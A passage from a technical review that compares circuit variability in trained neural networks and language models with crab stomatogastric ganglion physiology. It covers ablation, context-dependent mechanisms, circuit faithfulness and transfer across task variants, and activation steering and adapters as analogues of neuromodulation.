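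In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, setting activity to zero also pushed the largest models close to chance, where an advantage would have been hard to detect. Li and Subramani's conclusion is less sensitive to the method. Yavuz's experiments were small, with at most 11 two-step questions per model. They tested the sets with no neuron in common only by the model's scores, not by having it write out an answer.

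### How far the comparison with animals goes

Networks from different training runs are the best counterpart to individual crabs. In both cases, systems with similar outputs can differ internally, a single example can mislead, and new conditions can reveal differences that the original task does not. Several circuits within one network are more like the parallel pathways in one ganglion, such as the AB and PD inputs that both silence LP, than like differences between animals.

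Researchers have far better access to a trained network than to a crab. They can read every weight exactly, copy the network as often as they need, and ablate a unit in one copy while keeping the original. A physiologist cannot restore a neuron after killing it and can measure only a few of a crab's conductances, so much of the uncertainty about a crab comes from missing measurements.

Méloux and colleagues had every measurement of their XOR network, and tens of thousands of explanations still fitted it. Measuring every conductance in a crab would settle that crab's parameters, but physiologists would still have to decide which description of its circuit to accept. For example, all three values are known for the toy cell at (3, 1, 1), but g₃ can still be described either as the current that balances g₁ or as one of two inward currents that together balance it.

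The causes of variation are also easier to isolate in trained networks than in wild crabs, which differ from one another in many ways at once. A researcher can repeat a training run exactly by fixing the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the details of the computation, and can then change one of these at a time.

Training also has no obvious equivalent of the calcium rule, which regulates a neuron throughout its life without any information about the rhythm. Training changes weights to reduce the error in the network's final output, and in the networks described here it then stops. If a neuron loses one type of channel, the others may slowly change to compensate, but a trained network's weights stay the same when a researcher ablates a unit.

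Language models do show a faster kind of compensation. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described the "Hydra effect", in which ablating an important attention head causes later parts of the network to contribute more. The weights do not change, and the effect disappears as soon as the researcher restores the head. Similarly, LP fires sooner when its inhibition weakens because other currents are already there to respond. Retraining a damaged network would be closer to homeostasis, since its remaining weights could adjust to the damage.

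## Trained networks whose mechanism depends on context

A trained network's weights stay fixed while it runs, but they can carry out different computations in different contexts, much as one set of connections in the STG produces several rhythms. For example, suppose a single unit adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, and fires when the sum exceeds a threshold.

| x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Fires at threshold 0.5 | Fires at threshold 1.5 |
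|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | yes |

With the same two connections, the unit computes OR at the lower threshold and AND at the higher one. A context signal c with a weight of −1 can switch the unit between the two. The unit then fires when x₁ + x₂ − c > 0.5, which is OR when c is 0 and AND when c is 1. In the XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, the researcher chose the threshold for interpreting the activity, so the same activity could be interpreted as either OR or AND. Here the threshold is part of the unit, so changing it changes which inputs make the unit fire.

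Scaling the connections can also turn OR into AND. If both weights fall from 1 to 0.4, the possible sums are 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and only the last exceeds the threshold of 0.5. If only the second weight falls, to zero, the unit copies x₁ and ignores x₂. Changing the threshold cannot do this while the weights are equal, because either input alone gives the same sum.

### Changing gain without changing weights

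Units in recurrent networks usually respond smoothly to input. If a unit's output is tanh(x), its gain, the slope of that output, is 1 − tanh²(x), which is 1 at x = 0 and about 0.42 at x = 1. A steady input that moves the unit from x = 0 to x = 1 therefore reduces the effect of small signals on its targets to about 42 per cent, as if all its outgoing connections had weakened. Pessoa (2024), in *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems*, cites a model of the motor cortex in which changing only the gain gave a circuit with fixed connection weights substantially different functions.

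*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* traces such a switch in detail. Each of the 20 networks had 100 units and had to produce one of four rhythms. A 0.1-second pulse selected the rhythm, which the network then had to sustain for more than four seconds without input.

In many networks, largely the same units produced the beta rhythm (14 to 29 Hz) and the gamma rhythm (30 to 50 Hz), but the average activity of units across the whole network shifted between them. In one such network, the researchers found a state near each average that would persist if undisturbed, but from which any small disturbance grew into an oscillation. The calculated frequency was 27.7 Hz for beta and 34.4 Hz for gamma. When started from each average with no input, the network oscillated at 26.6 Hz for beta and 32.0 Hz for gamma.

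The shift in average activity changed the units' gains, from a mean of 0.79 during beta to 0.86 during gamma in a representative network. When the researchers kept the weights fixed and moved only the gains, in small steps, from their beta to their gamma values, the calculated frequency moved smoothly from one band to the other.

Two coupled units show why gain affects frequency. If each unit drives the other with strength b but opposite sign, and both have gain g and time constant τ, small oscillations have the frequency

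f = g b / (2πτ)

so frequency rises in proportion to gain. An increase from 0.79 to 0.86 would take 27.7 Hz to about 30 Hz, which is less than the difference between the two calculated frequencies. The pattern of gain changes across units therefore probably matters as well as the average.

The networks switched from alpha (8 to 13 Hz) to beta in two ways. In 7 networks, the alpha oscillations of individual units died down. In the other 13, the units kept oscillating at the alpha frequency but out of step, so their oscillations cancelled in the network's averaged output. In single-unit recordings from these 13 networks, the alpha rhythm would appear to have continued.

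In these experiments the new rhythm outlasts the pulse, whereas a neuromodulator's effect normally fades after the substance is gone. The rhythm persists because the network has several self-sustaining states, and the pulse only moves it from one to another.

### Added input and scaled synapses

Vedovati and Ching (2024), in *Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics*, compared modulation of the units' excitability with modulation of the synapses in recurrent networks described by

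τ dx/dt = −x + [J ∘ (1 + αM)] tanh(x) + Bu + βDc

x is the state of the units, J contains the connections, u is the stimulus and c is the context signal. The last term adds a steady input to each unit, which changes its excitability. The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the matrix M = H diag(c) Hᵀ, which depends on the context, scales each connection separately. Setting α to zero leaves only excitability modulation, and setting β to zero leaves only synaptic modulation.

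The networks had to remember a point on a circle through a delay and then give a response that depended on the context. Networks with excitability modulation needed up to six times as many units as networks with synaptic modulation to handle the same number of contexts. The single threshold unit may show why. Synaptic scaling can remove one connection and leave the others, whereas the steady input used in excitability modulation acts on a whole unit, so the network may need separate units for different contexts.

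The remembered points formed a ring in the space of the networks' activity. From one context to the next, excitability modulation shifted the ring, and synaptic modulation rotated it.

Networks with both kinds of modulation tolerated noise in the context signal much better than networks with either kind alone. Although they could change only their modulation, they also learned a fifth context faster than an ordinary network that could change all its weights. Part of this advantage may come from the combined networks having about twice as many adjustable modulation parameters. The comparison of capacity used the error after a fixed 1,000 rounds of training, so it doesn't separate how much a network can hold from how fast it learns.

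### Rats that switch by different mechanisms

Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, found variation both between individuals and between contexts in a single task. Rats heard 1.3 seconds of randomly timed pulses, each from the left or right and each high or low in pitch. In some blocks they had to turn towards the side with more pulses, and in others they had to turn right if most pulses were high and left if most were low, so the same sound could require opposite responses.

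The researchers assumed that the brain stores the running total as a position along a line in the space of neural activity, the choice axis. A pulse pushes the activity in some direction i. After the brief disturbance has died away, the lasting movement along the axis is s · i, where the selection vector s describes how much of a push in each direction the circuit retains. To solve the task, a rat needs s · i to be larger for a relevant pulse than for an irrelevant one. With Δ for the difference between the two contexts and a bar for their average,

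Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī

The input or the circuit's own dynamics can thus change between contexts. The input can change along the choice axis or perpendicular to it, so there are three mechanisms in all. The table gives a two-dimensional example of each, with the choice axis as the first coordinate.

| What changes | s and i, relevant pulse | s and i, irrelevant pulse | Movement at once | Lasting movement |
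|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, along the axis | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 against 0 | 1 against 0 |
| Input, at right angles | (1, 1) and (1, 0) | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1 against 1 | 1 against 0 |
| Selection vector | (1, 1) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 against 0 | 1 against 0 |

All three solve the task, but only the first separates relevant from irrelevant pulses immediately. In recordings from seven rats that all performed well, the speed of this separation varied widely between rats, and even between location and pitch in the same rat.

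The speed of the separation should also affect behaviour. If the separation takes time to develop, pulses just before the decision should have similar effects whether or not they are relevant. Pagan and colleagues measured this effect of timing on the rats' choices, and it correlated with the neural measure as predicted (r = −0.73). Shared noise is an unlikely explanation because they used pulses from the first half of each sound for the neural measure and from the second half for the behavioural one. However, the correlation is based on 14 points from seven rats, and the measure cannot distinguish the second mechanism from the third.

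The group also trained 1,000 artificial networks on the task, and most ended up with a mechanism close to the one that changes the selection vector. The group could construct networks with any mixture of the three mechanisms, and the averaged activity of these networks looked much like the animals'. Averaged recordings therefore could not have shown which mechanism a rat used, and relying on the trained networks would have pointed to only one of the three.

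A network's connections can limit which mechanisms it can use. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, studied networks whose recurrent weights form a rank-one matrix, the product of one column of numbers and one row. These networks can solve the rats' task only by changing the input, because their selection vector points in the same direction in every context. Changing the selection vector requires a higher-rank matrix.

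### Several mechanisms within one language task

To extract a circuit from a language model, researchers usually average each connection's effect over many examples of a task. They then check the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the model's behaviour when they ablate everything else:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

Here m is the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, and "empty" means every connection is ablated. If the full model scores 4, the empty model −1 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8.

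Averaging over examples assumes that the model handles them all in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when it does not. They extracted one circuit from the language model Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mix of two tasks, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box.

| Circuit extracted from | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
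|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, although the two separate circuits barely worked on each other's task. Of its connections, 28 per cent were in both separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the box circuit and 2 per cent in neither. High faithfulness is therefore not evidence of a single mechanism. A physiologist who pooled recordings of the crab's MCN1 and CabPK chewing rhythms could similarly mistake a list of every current that either rhythm needs for one mechanism.

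Rai and colleagues then looked for different mechanisms within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter but not the rule that links question and answer. They extracted a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it performed worse on another variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than the sampling noise. In the name task, the model reads a sentence in which one of two people gives something away, and it has to name the other person.

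| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways. The 86 one-way transfers are ambiguous, since the model may use two partly different mechanisms, or one variant may need only part of the other's mechanism. In Llama, for example, a circuit from sums of three numbers also handled sums of two, but a circuit from sums of two did not handle sums of three. Only the seven pairs that failed both ways are strong evidence of separate mechanisms. About three quarters of the pairs come from the box task, so the totals mostly describe that task.

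Sequence completion transferred in every case, which agrees with Bayat Makou and colleagues' result for rare and common words. So how much a mechanism varies seems to depend on the task.

To separate mechanisms without knowing the variants in advance, Rai and colleagues grouped examples by which connections mattered for each one, then extracted a circuit from each group. In mixtures of different tasks, every group contained examples of only one task. Within tasks, grouping clearly divided four of the seven pairs that had failed both ways, with different circuits working for different variants, while random splitting divided two. For pairs outside these seven, grouping was not consistently better than random splitting. The researchers also told the method how many variants each within-task mixture contained, which they would not know for a new task.

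### How much the wording matters

A model may process two prompts differently even when a human reader would treat them as the same task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that circuits for different prompt templates overlapped little. It argues that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

Low overlap between circuits is weak evidence on its own, since repeated extractions also differed in the Pythia models. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes the necessary comparison, using models that grade text, for example by rating how similar two sentences are. Rewording the instruction changed a circuit about as much as extracting it again from a different half of the same data. In one case, the circuits for reworded prompts shared 74.9 per cent of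 their connections, compared with 65 to 70 per cent for the circuits from the two halves.

Renaming the prompt's field labels lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 percentage points. In the worst case, the overlap was about the same as between different grading tasks, although the circuits still shared more than 45 per cent of their components. Some format changes therefore alter the connections a model uses, though an ordinary paraphrase may not.

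Components can also stay the same while the signals they respond to change. In GPT-2 small, one attention head helps with the name task by copying the right name into the answer. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that this head kept its role but responded to completely different signals when the order of the names changed, which a list of components would not show.

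### Prompts and neuromodulators

A prompt is more like a fast synaptic input than a neuromodulator, although prompts and neuromodulators both change what a fixed set of connections does. A neuromodulator changes parameters such as the maximal conductances, whereas a fast synaptic input changes only the voltage and the positions of the gates. A prompt similarly changes the model's activity but not its weights.

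Attention makes the difference smaller. An attention head scores pairs of positions in the text according to their activity, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. These shares set how much information each position receives from the others. If two earlier positions have scores of 3 and 1, their shares are

e³/(e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88 and e¹/(e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.12

Another prompt might reverse the scores, so that the second position supplies 88 per cent. In effect, the prompt changes the strength of the connections between positions without changing the weights. It also remains available to every later position, so an instruction at the start can affect the whole text, as a steady hormone level affects every cycle of a rhythm.

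Receptors limit a neuromodulator's targets, but a prompt has no fixed targets because the effect of each word depends on the words around it. However, all the effects of a prompt pass through activity that a researcher can record, so anyone with the weights and a complete record of the activity in one run can calculate the strength of every connection in that run.

Two common interventions are closer to neuromodulation. The first, called activation steering, adds a fixed vector v to the activity in one layer. For a unit that reads this activity h through weights w with bias b,

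w · (h + v) + b = w · h + (b + w · v)

so adding the vector has the same effect on this unit as changing its bias by w · v. In the threshold unit, a change of −1 turns OR into AND. The equivalence is exact only for units that read the activity directly, and the rescaling that language models apply between layers disturbs it. Steering corresponds to Vedovati and Ching's excitability modulation, and in the STG to injecting a steady current. It is a cruder tool than I_MI, whose size depends on the cell's voltage.

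The second is a low-rank adapter, a small trained correction that researchers add to a large weight matrix. It consists of two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 weights, compared with about 16.8 million in the original. Researchers can switch the adapter on and off without changing the original weights, much as a physiologist adds a peptide to the bath and washes it out.

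| Intervention | What it changes | Nearest counterpart in the STG |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | activity, and through it the attention shares | fast synaptic input |
| Added activation vector | in effect, the biases of units that read it | steady injected current |
| Scaling a unit's output | all its outgoing weights together | a peptide that strengthens a neuron's synapses |
| Low-rank adapter | many weights, in a coordinated pattern | a modulator that acts on many cells and synapses |

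The adapter is the closest match to a neuromodulator in what it changes, but training can adjust an adapter's weights in any direction that reduces the error, while a neuromodulator can act only on the channels and synapses that its receptors control.

### Stating the conditions of a circuit claim

STG physiologists normally report the species, the temperature, whether the modulatory nerve is intact and which substances are in the bath. A claim about a circuit in a language model needs similar details, starting with which model was studied. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares the name task across four models. In GPT-2 small and the much larger OLMoE, the most important attention heads copied names to the output. In Pythia 1B the most important heads attended to the previous word, and in OLMo 1B they suppressed the repeated name. The three larger models all solved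 the task almost perfectly, so their performance did not reflect these differences in mechanism.

The claim should also name the task variants, the prompt format, the extraction method and the kind of ablation. Without the extraction method, others may be unable to reproduce a result, since the two methods Li and Subramani compared picked out largely different circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent calls for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and prove wrong. Naming the conditions helps with both, because another group then knows which test would count against the claim.

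Conditions can also be too narrow. Describing a separate circuit for every prompt would be accurate but would not help predict anything about the next prompt. Reporting where a circuit was found and how far it transfers is more useful. For the box task in the model Qwen2.5-7B, Rai and colleagues extracted a circuit from questions about the first object in the list. Its faithfulness was 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.
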